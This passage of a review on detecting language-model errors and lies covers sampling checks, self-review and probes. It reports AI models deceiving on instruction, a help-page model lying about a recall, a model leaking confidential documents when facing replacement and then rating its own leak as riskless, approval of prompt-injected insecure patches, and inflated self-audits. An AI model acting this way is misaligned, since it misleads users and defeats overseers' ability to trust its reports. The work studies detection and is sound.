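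That warning can disappear when training changes the answer itself, as in the backdoored models that reported high belief in their false answers. In one based on Qwen2.5-72B, belief, commitment and token probability all had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56, so none of the three measures separated the false answers from the true ones.

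## Does comparing several answers to the same question expose errors?

Comparing several answers exposes errors that change from run to run, but it does little to expose errors or lies that the model repeats.

### Known facts recur and invented ones vary

Given the words "Lionel Messi is a", a language model puts most of its probability on "footballer", because Messi appears many times in its training data. Given "John Smith is a", it spreads the probability over many occupations and samples one. On a second run, the model will still call Messi a footballer, but it may give John Smith a different occupation. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) introduced a check based on this contrast that needs only the model's text.

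The model first writes its answer, then 20 more answers to the same prompt at a higher temperature, which makes them more varied. For each sentence of the original answer, a language model labels each of the 20 samples "yes" if it supports the sentence and "no" if it doesn't. The sentence's suspicion score is the fraction of samples labeled "no".

Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT, which compares several answers to the same question, on 238 Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3, after labelling all 1,908 sentences by hand. They measured how well it found inaccurate sentences using the area under the precision-recall curve. Random scoring would get 0.730, the share of sentences that were inaccurate. SelfCheckGPT reached 0.934, and the best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities reached 0.875. Both scores are high partly because so many of the sentences were inaccurate. When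 the task was to find the completely wrong sentences in passages that were not entirely invented, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.532, against 0.297 for random scoring. Comparing the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised that to 0.653.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

Semantic entropy uses the same idea to score a whole question. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) compute it in four steps.

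1. Sample $M$ answers to the question $x$. They use ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Estimate the probability of each group $C_i$ by adding up the probabilities of its answers, then rescale so that the groups sum to 1. If the developer does not expose token probabilities, use the group's share of the samples, $n_i/M$, which works about as well.
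4. Compute the entropy of the groups:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_i P(C_i\mid x)\,\ln P(C_i\mid x)$$

The result is 0 when every sample means the same thing, and $\ln M$ when no two do (2.30 for ten samples).

Suppose a customer asks the appliance maker's help page how long the heater's warranty lasts, and the model has never seen the warranty terms. Of ten samples, four say two years, three say three years, two say one year and one says five years. Using the shares as probabilities,

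$$\mathrm{SE}=-(0.4\ln 0.4+0.3\ln 0.3+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 1.28$$

With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the question goes to a member of staff, which is the right outcome because at least six of the ten answers must be wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues ran the method on five question sets with six open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its AUROC averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a probe on the model's final activations.

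Longer answers are harder to compare, because two biographies of the same person may differ only because they cover different events. A model therefore splits a long answer into single claims and writes questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three more times, and the claim's score is the average entropy over its questions.

The step that groups answers by meaning can go wrong. One model was asked several times when BSkyB launched its digital service, and its answers included both 1998 and 1 October 1998. The software treated these as different in meaning, so it flagged a correct answer.

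### Later results are less favourable

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) runs the same test on 16 detectors across 17 datasets, with five samples per question for the methods that need them. The table gives the AUROC on question answering for four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| Check | Extra answers needed | AUROC, lowest and highest of four models |
|---|---|---|
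| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.59–0.66 |
| SelfCheckGPT (two versions) | 5 | 0.60–0.74 |
| Stated confidence | none | 0.62–0.68 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | none | 0.67–0.76 |
| P(True) | none | 0.68–0.77 |

On all four models, P(True) and the token probabilities of a single answer both did better than semantic entropy, which reverses the 2024 result. Semantic entropy was tested under harder conditions, with half as many samples. The average also includes multiple-choice questions and questions that come with a source passage, which probably leave less room for answers to vary. Farquhar and colleagues had removed such passages because their models made too few errors with them. The choice of questions matters a lot. In *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026), the AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.56 to 0.88 across test sets and seven models.

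Grouping by meaning may also add little when answers are short. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, with a simple count of shared words on 200 trivia questions per model. On a small Llama model, the shared-word count scored 0.836 and semantic entropy scored 0.691. On a small Qwen model, the scores were 0.873 and 0.892, respectively. With so few questions, neither difference is reliable.

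### Errors that every sample repeats

Asked ten times for the safe load of the extension leads, which changed after its training data ended, the model might give the old figure nine times and another figure once:

$$\mathrm{SE}=-(0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.33$$

The entropy is below the threshold of 0.5, so the customer sees the outdated and possibly dangerous figure. But if the software counts "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and the samples split evenly between them, the entropy is 0.69 and a correct answer is held back. All the samples come from the same weights, so drawing more of them produces different wording and guesses but doesn't add any facts the model lacks.

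Popular misconceptions can also produce consistent wrong answers, which are hard to detect by comparison. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a mean semantic entropy of 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, with an AUROC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. A model can also be consistently wrong on a question it can answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents wrong answers with high probability and low semantic entropy from models that gave the right answer under another prompt.

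Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted such cases in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable token, then drew 15 random samples. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing. Under this strict definition, the nine-out-of-ten case above counts as inconsistent.

In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of all errors, so comparing sampled answers may catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

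Tan and colleagues then tested four families of detector on each kind of error separately. The figures below are averages over four models and both sets of questions.

| Detector | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, tested on the set it was trained on | 0.91 | 0.81 |
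| Probe, tested on the other set | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition. These errors were selected because all their samples agree, so their entropy is near zero. Some correct answers show a little disagreement, which makes the errors look slightly safer than the correct answers. The drop in the other rows is more informative because those detectors do not compare samples. Self-consistent errors also look more like correct answers in their token probabilities and activations.

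The number of errors that count as self-consistent also depends on the sampling temperature. Tan and colleagues used 0.5 and Farquhar and colleagues used 1, and *HACK* (2025) found more errors with low semantic entropy at 0.5 than at 1. Raising the temperature helps only up to a point. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) cautions that a chat model's answers may vary little in meaning even when the model is uncertain, and that forcing more variety makes the samples unstable.

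A model that gives the same answer each time a question is resampled may change its answer when the question is reworded. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B trivia and other factual questions in many equivalent wordings. Of the questions the models first got wrong, they answered 62% correctly under at least one variation in wording, instructions or sampling settings, and 36% wrongly under every variation with no sign of doubt. When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", that 36% fell to 4%, because the model now admitted uncertainty at least once on most of these questions.

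The remaining 4% were harder to detect. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed 50% of them on average, compared with 34% of the persistent errors before the invitation, although the miss rates varied enormously between detectors. Kim and colleagues used the rewordings only to label the errors, so their results do not show how well a check that compares rewordings would perform. (Readers who follow up these papers should know that Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for errors that vary between samples, and Kim and colleagues use it for errors that persist.)

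### Having a second model read the answer

Different models often have different fixed errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues used this to improve their probe. They pass the question and the first model's answer through a second model, train another probe on the second model's activations, and mix the two scores:

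$$\text{score}=(1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{own}}+\lambda\,s_{\text{second}}$$

Tan and colleagues choose the weight $\lambda$ on a separate set of labelled answers. The mixed score raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86 when training and test questions came from the same set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they did not. If scores follow bell curves of equal width and the check is allowed to flag 10% of correct answers, the increase from 0.81 to 0.86 lowers the miss rate from about 52% to 40%. A real pipeline may miss more, because these probes were trained on self-consistent errors alone, and a pipeline would need one probe to detect both kinds of error.

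Most of the gain can come from the second model. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, a probe on that model's activations scored 0.825. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874 by itself, and adding Qwen2.5-7B's activations raised that only to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weight was $\lambda=1$, which ignores the first model's activations. The check is then no longer a self-check, and it depends on how rarely the two models make the same error.

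### When one fabrication leads to another

In a long answer, a model can build on its own mistakes. Suppose someone asks the help page's model about the history of the heater, and it writes that the design came from Norway. Several countries were plausible just before it wrote "Norway", but the model continues from that word and goes on to describe engineers in Oslo. These later sentences read as settled detail, even though they follow from a single guess.

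*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined unsupported claims made by Qwen3 models, using Claude with web search to check each claim. At the first unsupported claim, the model's uncertainty about the next token jumped, then fell halfway back to normal in less than one token. Its disagreement with a larger model took roughly three to five tokens to fall by half.

Errors also tended to follow other errors. In answers by the 8-billion-parameter model that contained both supported and unsupported claims, 50% of claims were unsupported when the previous claim was unsupported, compared with 29% when it was supported. The ratio of these rates was 1.71, compared with 1.08 for the smallest model. The larger model was still more accurate overall, as 35% of its claims were unsupported, versus 63% of the smallest model's.

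Part of this clustering may arise because neighbouring claims concern the same obscure subject. To test for a causal effect, Chakrabarti took answers with two fabrications in a row and used a larger model to adjust the token probabilities in the text between them. This prevented 21 to 60% of the second fabrications. But the test included only answers whose second claim was false, so generating that claim again without the adjustment would probably also have prevented some of these fabrications.

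In four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower on the fabrications that directly followed the first one than on the first one itself. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. There were also almost four times as many later fabrications as first ones (10,900 against 2,858), so a check that reacts mainly to the first error in a run would miss most of the false claims.

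Chakrabarti's scoring method may be a second reason for the drop. The entropy came from 25 fresh answers to the original prompt, each of which could support a claim, contradict it or not address it. If none of the 25 mentions engineers in Oslo, they all fall into the last group and the entropy is zero, as if all 25 had confirmed the claim. SelfCheckGPT would give the same claim the highest suspicion score, because no sample supports it. Asking a direct question about each claim, as Farquhar and colleagues do, produces answers that address the claim but can reintroduce the error, because a question like "Where in Norway did the engineers test the heater?" already contains the false premise. Chakrabarti reports no entropy for supported claims, so the drop doesn't give us a miss rate.

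### Why a stable lie escapes

Disagreement between samples shows that a model is uncertain about what to say, but not necessarily about what is true. When the help page lies about the recall, for example, every sample starts from the same instructions, so the denial does not vary. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method cannot detect such lies, or errors learned from bad training data.

Comparing answers can expose lies that vary between runs. A model that has to invent a false answer may invent a different one each time, and a model that lies on only half its runs will contradict itself. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) suggests that models differ widely in how consistently they lie. The researchers told models to deceive, then asked a follow-up question after each false answer. OpenAI's o1 gave a second false answer consistent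 with the first in 263 of 383 cases (69%), and GPT-4o did so in 173 of 244 (71%) when the instruction was in the user's message. Google's Gemini did so in only 23 of 544 (4%), because it nearly always stopped deceiving at the follow-up. The models could see their first answer when they gave the second, so these figures are only a rough guide to how consistent independent samples would be.

Changing the question is a better way to expose a lie the model tells consistently than repeating the question. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) pairs a complex question with a simple one on the same matter and looks for cases where the model gets the simple one right and the complex one wrong. A model that is sincerely and consistently mistaken gets both wrong, so its answers don't contradict each other. The method can still misclassify a lack of ability as deceit, because a model that guesses when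 the complex question is too hard will show the same pattern.

### When the extra samples are worth their cost

With ten samples, semantic entropy takes about eleven times as much computation as writing one answer, not counting the calls that compare meanings. SelfCheckGPT takes more computation on long text. The GPT-3 passages had eight sentences on average, so checking each sentence against 20 samples took about 160 judgements per passage. Most of these added little, since the correlation between SelfCheckGPT's scores and human ratings of whole passages was 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with 20.

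A developer should therefore first try the signals that need little computation. For Llama 3.2 3B, Li and colleagues found that the best comparison of sampled texts and the token probabilities of one answer both had an AUROC of 0.71 on question answering. Comparing samples did better than token probabilities on science problems (0.74 against 0.51) and code (0.72 against 0.54). But on code, P(True) reached 0.77 with a single extra call to the model.

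Sampling makes most sense when only the model's text output is available, nobody has labelled examples to train a probe, and a wrong answer would do much more harm than the expense of generating ten extra answers. Semantic entropy is a property of the question rather than of any one answer, so the appliance maker could compute it once for each common question on its help page, spreading the cost over many customers, and send questions whose answers vary in meaning to staff. This check would still miss the outdated load figure, so for safety questions the money would be better spent on looking up the current manual.

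## Can a model find the faults in work it has just produced?

A model can find some of the faults in work it has just produced. It does best when an answer is easy to check, and it is more lenient when the conversation presents the work as the model's own.

### Gates and revisions

A coding agent writes a patch (a set of changes to a program's files) to fix a bug, and the developer asks the agent to review the patch before merging it into the main code. The agent lists problems, scores the patch for correctness or says whether to approve it. Assistants that use tools can also review their actions. An assistant about to forward an email might first rate the risk from 0 to 10, and the surrounding software might block the action if the rating is above 6.

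Used like this, self-review is a gate, and it has a miss rate and a false-alarm rate like any other check. Developers also use it to revise work, which is harder, because the model has to notice a fault and repair it without damaging anything else. Suppose a model gets a share $a$ of its first answers right, and the review repairs a share $r$ of the wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by

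$$\Delta=(1-a)\,r-a\,s$$

The more accurate the model already is, the more it matters how often a review turns right answers into wrong ones. At 95.5% accuracy, right answers outnumber wrong ones by 21 to 1, so even a review that fixes every error lowers accuracy if it spoils more than 4.7% of the right answers.

### From self-critique to reasoning models

By 2023, several groups had reported that models improved their answers by criticising them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced much of the improvement to outside help. Some experiments had used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without it, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0%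 after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, probably because the wrong options were plausible and asking the model to look for problems pushed it towards them.

In another experiment, the review prompt contained instructions missing from the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues added those instructions to the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8%, and revising them lowered the score to 75.1%.

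Newer models can improve their answers without such help, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models revise their answers to several kinds of problem. In one kind, the model has to find values that make a long logical formula true, which is hard to do but easy to check. Another kind consists of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Their published counts give the following rates of repair and damage:

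| Model | Task | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Logical formulas | 74% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Logical formulas | 68% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Expert questions | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Expert questions | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Expert questions | 16% | 27% |

All three models became slightly more accurate on the expert questions, but for the two weaker ones this is only weak evidence that they can find faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 11% of the questions right at first, so it had few right answers to spoil, and its revisions were not much better than new guesses. On the formulas, the same model corrected most of its errors and spoiled no right answers. Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how checkable each part of a broad reasoning benchmark was. Self-review tended to help more on the more checkable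 tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

Reasoning models often review their work unprompted by continuing to think after they reach an answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight such models on mathematics problems, and defined "reflection" as everything after the first candidate answer. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

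The 2% figure is not a catch rate, because many of the first answers were already right. But the models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is the opposite of what a good checker would do. When Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on examples with more reflection, accuracy rose by about four points, nearly all because first answers improved. So reasoning training may have improved these models' first attempts more than their ability to find faults afterwards.

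### Errors a model fixes only in someone else's text

A model that leaves an error in its work may not know enough to recognise it, or it may know enough and still not correct it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these two explanations by putting the same error in two places. For example, a user's message might ask for 1 + 1 and propose the answer 3, and the model then replies. In the other version, the model's own reply already contains "The answer is 3" and the model continues from there. The blind spot is the proportion of its correcting ability that the model loses in the second version:

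$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{P(\text{right final answer}\mid\text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right final answer}\mid\text{error in the user's message})}$$

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training. It was 97% for Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics, so the model almost never corrected an error in its own text that it could correct in a user's. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

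Training data seems to be a large part of the cause of the blind spot. In five widely used collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no word such as "Wait" or "However" that might begin a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced it by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some corrected errors in their own text slightly more often than errors in the user's.

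The 64.5% is a relative loss between the two placements, not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in use. Tsui planted the errors and did not ask the models to review anything. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and not corrected, and moved them into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Whose error it appears to be therefore explains only a small share of these misses.

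Reasoning training doesn't guarantee that a model judges its own reasoning well either. *RiddleBench* (2025) asked the reasoning model QwQ 32B to judge flawed solutions to puzzles. The model succeeded on 44.1% of another model's solutions and 17.3% of its own. This comparison is less controlled than Tsui's because the two sets contain different errors. A model may be worse at spotting the kinds of errors it tends to make, even when they are presented as someone else's.

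### The same work, presented in different ways

Khullar and colleagues ask the model for a verdict, so their experiments are closer to how self-review is used in practice. They measure what they call self-attribution bias, in which a model rates an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

To isolate this bias, Khullar and colleagues keep the action fixed and change only whether it appears in the same reply as the rating, in an earlier reply, or in a user's message in a fresh context. The work's quality and style stay the same, so they can't explain any difference in the ratings. The researchers separately vary who really produced the action, to test whether the prompt's wording and layout are enough to cause the bias or whether the model must be judging something it wrote.

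They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, released in 2024 and 2025, on two coding tasks and two tool-use tasks:

- The first coding task uses SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. The model writes a patch and rates its correctness, and the project's tests then show whether the patch works. Khullar and colleagues chose bugs that an older Llama model had failed to fix, so that wrong patches would be common.
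- In the second, the code contains planted comments, apparently from a maintainer, that encourage insecure changes. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that the model reads. Khullar and colleagues kept only patches that followed the bad instruction, then asked how risky each one was and whether to approve it.
- One tool-use task has 200 prepared situations involving phishing emails, fake technical support, malware pop-ups and legitimate notices.
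- In the other, an assistant in a simulated company faces replacement and has the means to email confidential documents to outsiders.

On the first task, GPT-5's ratings of its patches in a fresh context separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier reply and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated it in the same reply. If scores follow bell curves of equal width and the developer accepts wrongly flagging 10% of working patches, the share of broken patches missed rises from about 2% in a fresh context to 24% when the patch was in an earlier reply and 33% when it was in the same reply. Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, so lowering every score by the same amount would not restore the AUROC.

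The bias also affected decisions. In one setting with planted comments, a model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the conversation presented the patch as its own. In the simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context and 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

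Every model showed the bias in some setting, though not in all. The bias was weaker and less consistent on exam questions and ethics essays. Khullar and colleagues did not test long sessions with many steps, which is how people now use coding agents, and they did not establish what inside the model causes the bias.

### What the model is told about authorship

Telling the model that someone else wrote the work is unlikely to cure the bias, because explicit statements of authorship made little difference to its ratings. When an insecure patch appeared in a user's message, naming the model, another model or nobody as the author changed the patch's average rating by no more than about half a point out of ten. The large shifts came when the patch was in the model's part of the conversation and the model had really written it.

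Telling a model that it wrote something had little effect on the ratings in Khullar and colleagues' study, but it is not safe to assume that such labels are always harmless in other tasks. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models arguments against answers they had given. On average, the models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often when the prompt attributed the argument to one of their own earlier sessions than when it gave no source, because the attribution lent weight to the objection.

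Khullar and colleagues found that letting Claude Sonnet 4 spend more tokens on reasoning before it rated its insecure code did not steadily reduce the bias. The bias did weaken in some cases, and they suggest this may be because a long chain of thought makes the conversation look less like the one in which the model wrote the code.

### Why stored examples flatter a self-reviewer

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a coding agent can review its own patches. The convenient method is to collect a few hundred patches with known test results, insert each one into a conversation as if the agent had just written it, and ask the agent to rate it. The developer can reuse the same patches to compare every new model, but most of the patches will come from other models or from people.

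This test would have missed the problem in Khullar and colleagues' experiment. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in either arrangement, even when the conversation presented the patches as Claude's own. In use, Claude would be rating patches it had written, and across their coding experiments the bias occurred mostly in such cases. A developer who relied on the stored patches would expect nearly perfect review and get something closer to GPT-5's 0.89.

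The developer would also choose the threshold from the wrong scores. If broken patches average 3 out of 10 in the stored test, a cut-off of 6 might look strict. But if the model gives its own broken patches an average of 5, many more will pass. In a fair test, the model writes new patches in the same kind of conversation it will have in use and rates them there. The developer then runs the project's tests to find out which patches were broken. This takes more work, and the developer has to repeat it for each new model.

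Tests on stored examples can reveal the bias. In the 200 tool-use situations, none of which the models had produced, models rated some actions as less risky when they were presented as the model's own. But if such a test shows no bias, that is only weak evidence that the reviewer will be impartial.

### Self-preference and better work

Researchers often discuss self-attribution bias together with self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own answers over other models' when judging both. Self-preference can come from the text itself, such as a familiar style, so it can occur even when the conversation doesn't present the work as the model's own. Khullar and colleagues rule it out as an explanation for their results by keeping the text the same throughout.

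A judge that often picks its own answers may also be right. If a strong model writes the best patch nine times in ten, an impartial judge would choose its patch that often too. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates this legitimate preference from a harmful one by using tasks whose answers can be marked right or wrong. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but when their answer was wrong, they were more inclined to favour it. Writing a long chain of thought before the verdict reduced this harmful preference but did not reduce the bias in Khullar and colleagues' experiment, so the two biases may need different remedies.

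A model judging answers to a hard question may favour its own wrong answer because any wrong answer could fool it, not because the answer is its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer from a model of similar ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

Controls like these sometimes reduce the measured effect but do not eliminate it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own answers to medical questions more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answers. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. Familiarity does not explain all of the bias either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared programs that a judge found about equally predictable,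 word by word. Among the most predictable, a ratio that would be 1 without self-preference was 1.48. It was 1.88 among the programs that the judge recognised as its own.

Moving the work into a new conversation for self-review therefore removes the cue that self-attribution bias depends on, but the text is unchanged, so any preference the model has for its own style remains.

### Audits that rank models the wrong way round

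Developers might also choose between models by asking each one how much of its output is unsupported and picking the one that reports the least. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) found that this can favour the wrong model.

In one study, 12 models were given three facts about an invented user and asked to write personal texts such as a dating profile, a letter of recommendation and a description of the user's home. In the next turn, each model listed the claims it had made about the user and marked which ones went beyond the evidence. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, then judged all 143,616 claims. In a sample of 400, it agreed with a human annotator on whether a claim was acceptable 95% of the time.

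| Model | Unsupported claims by its own audit | Unsupported claims by the outside judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Qwen3-8B reported the fewest unsupported claims of the 12 models, but the judge found the most in its work. Even if every claim it flagged was unsupported, its audit would have found only about 27% of such claims, assuming the model and the judge counted the same ones. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between self-audit and judge was −0.60, so models that reported fewer problems tended to have more. This estimate is very uncertain because there were so few models, with a 95% interval from −0.90 to +0.06. The safer conclusion is that self-reported totals are no guide to which model is better,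 not that they reliably rank the models backwards. The judge also came from the same developer as one of the models it ranked, which could have favoured that model.

The likely reason is that the models apply different standards. A lenient model calls almost any guess reasonable, while a strict one flags guesses that the judge accepts. The standard is more stable within one model, and the audits were useful for comparing that model's texts. The AUROC for identifying texts with an above-average share of unsupported claims ranged from 0.58 to 0.83 and exceeded 0.75 for nine of the 12 models. A developer could therefore use the audit to decide which of one model's texts to check first.

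It is unclear whether these inventions count as overconfidence, dishonesty or neither. When Sun and colleagues asked the models directly what they could infer about the user, the judge rejected only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences, so the models could evidently be more careful than they were when writing a profile. Sun and colleagues call this gap a form of behavioural dishonesty. But asking a model to describe a stranger's home encourages it to invent details, and a model that complies may not be asserting anything it believes to be false.

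A convincing self-critique is also poor evidence of good judgement. In the age-guessing test described earlier, Lee revealed the writers' true ages at the end of a session and asked the models to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical, and 68 of 114 mentioned stereotypes. Yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six models.

A self-check can also fail because the model is mistaken about what the user asked for. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) altered a small reasoning model's belief about the request. None of the 24 self-checks recovered the real request; they either reaffirmed the altered one or gave an evasive answer. The model can only compare its work with the request as it understands it, so a reliable check needs an unaltered copy of the request and a checker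 whose understanding of it has not been altered.

### Reviewing in a fresh context

The easiest remedy for self-attribution bias is to paste the finished work into a new conversation as a user's message and ask for a review. Khullar and colleagues recommend this over a follow-up question in the first conversation, although a follow-up is simpler and can save money by reusing computation. In their coding task, using a new conversation brought the AUROC back to 0.99.

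That figure isn't a reliable guide to fresh reviews in general. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested fresh reviews on 100 harder programming tasks, which on average require changes to 107 lines in four files. A new agent built on the same model received the task and the finished patch, then estimated the probability that the patch was correct. It could read the whole project but not run any code.

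| Model | Patches that worked | Mean estimate by a fresh reviewer | AUROC | AUROC when asked to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

These AUROCs are close to what random guessing would give. A pipeline that accepted every patch rated at 70% or more would let through 72% of the broken ones. The reviewers did slightly better when they estimated before any patch existed, although with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. In one case, a model gave a 45% probability of success beforehand because it saw that the task needed a detail it could not look up. Once there was a plausible patch to review, the estimate was 82%, but the patch failed.

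The models' estimates were too high for every combination of rater and author, so self-preference doesn't explain this overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than those of other models, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. The models seem to have trouble judging whether a complicated patch works, whoever wrote it.

Kaddour and colleagues got better results by telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The share of broken patches rated at 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. In one example, an ordinary reviewer gave a sensible-looking one-line change an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another function would still drop the new information, and gave the change 25%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the new instruction lowered the estimates for working and broken patches about equally, so recalibrating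 the ordinary scores would have been just as useful. The longer review also cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 reviews work better in a fresh session than in the original one. Song planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. The model found 27% of the errors in a fresh session and 28% in the original session. The fresh review raised fewer other complaints, so its F1 score (which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that match one) was slightly higher, at 28.6% against 27.1%, but that difference could easily be chance. The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage for fresh sessions, but Song later excluded a run whose records could not be verified and found that the advantage depended on one of the remaining runs.

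The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7% and mostly added false complaints. The errors in this test were planted rather than made by the model, and Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias weakest under that condition. Song's experiment may therefore understate the value of a fresh session for real mistakes, though the fresh session still missed 73% of the planted errors.

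A model can substantially improve its own code by reviewing it afresh when many of its first drafts are faulty. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models their own solutions to 116 programming problems, presented as submitted work, and asked for corrected versions. The models could not run any code. GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its 33 failing programs and broke six of its 83 working ones, which raised its pass rate from 71.6% to 84.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired three of ten and broke three of 106, so its pass rate stayed at 91.4%. Xiang and colleagues did not compare review with a second attempt from scratch, so some of GPT-5.5's gain may come from trying again rather than from finding faults. Review by a different model helped in one direction and did harm in the other.

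On the appliance maker's help page, a fresh reviewer would still pass the outdated load figure for the extension leads, because it has the same weights and so the same old figure. Whether it catches the lie about the recall depends on what the developer copies into the new conversation. If the reviewer sees only the question and the answer, it has no basis for objecting to the denial, because the recall notice is missing. If it also sees the company's instructions, it has the notice, but also the order to discourage returns that led to the lie. It would be sensible for the developer to include the notice and leave out the order, but that requires knowing in advance which instructions might make the model lie.

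## Do a model's internal activations reveal errors and lies that its words hide?

A model's activations can reveal errors and lies that its words hide, but a probe that works on one kind of lie often fails on another. In the most favourable recent study, a strict detection threshold still missed more than half of the lies that six of the eight specially trained models told about their hidden goals.

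### How a linear probe works

Suppose the appliance maker runs an open-weight model and wants to know when the model is lying on the help page. The activations of one layer at one token form a list called an activation vector, $h$, which has 5,120 entries in Qwen3.6-27B. Some weighted sum of these entries may tend to be higher when the model lies, although no single entry marks a lie.

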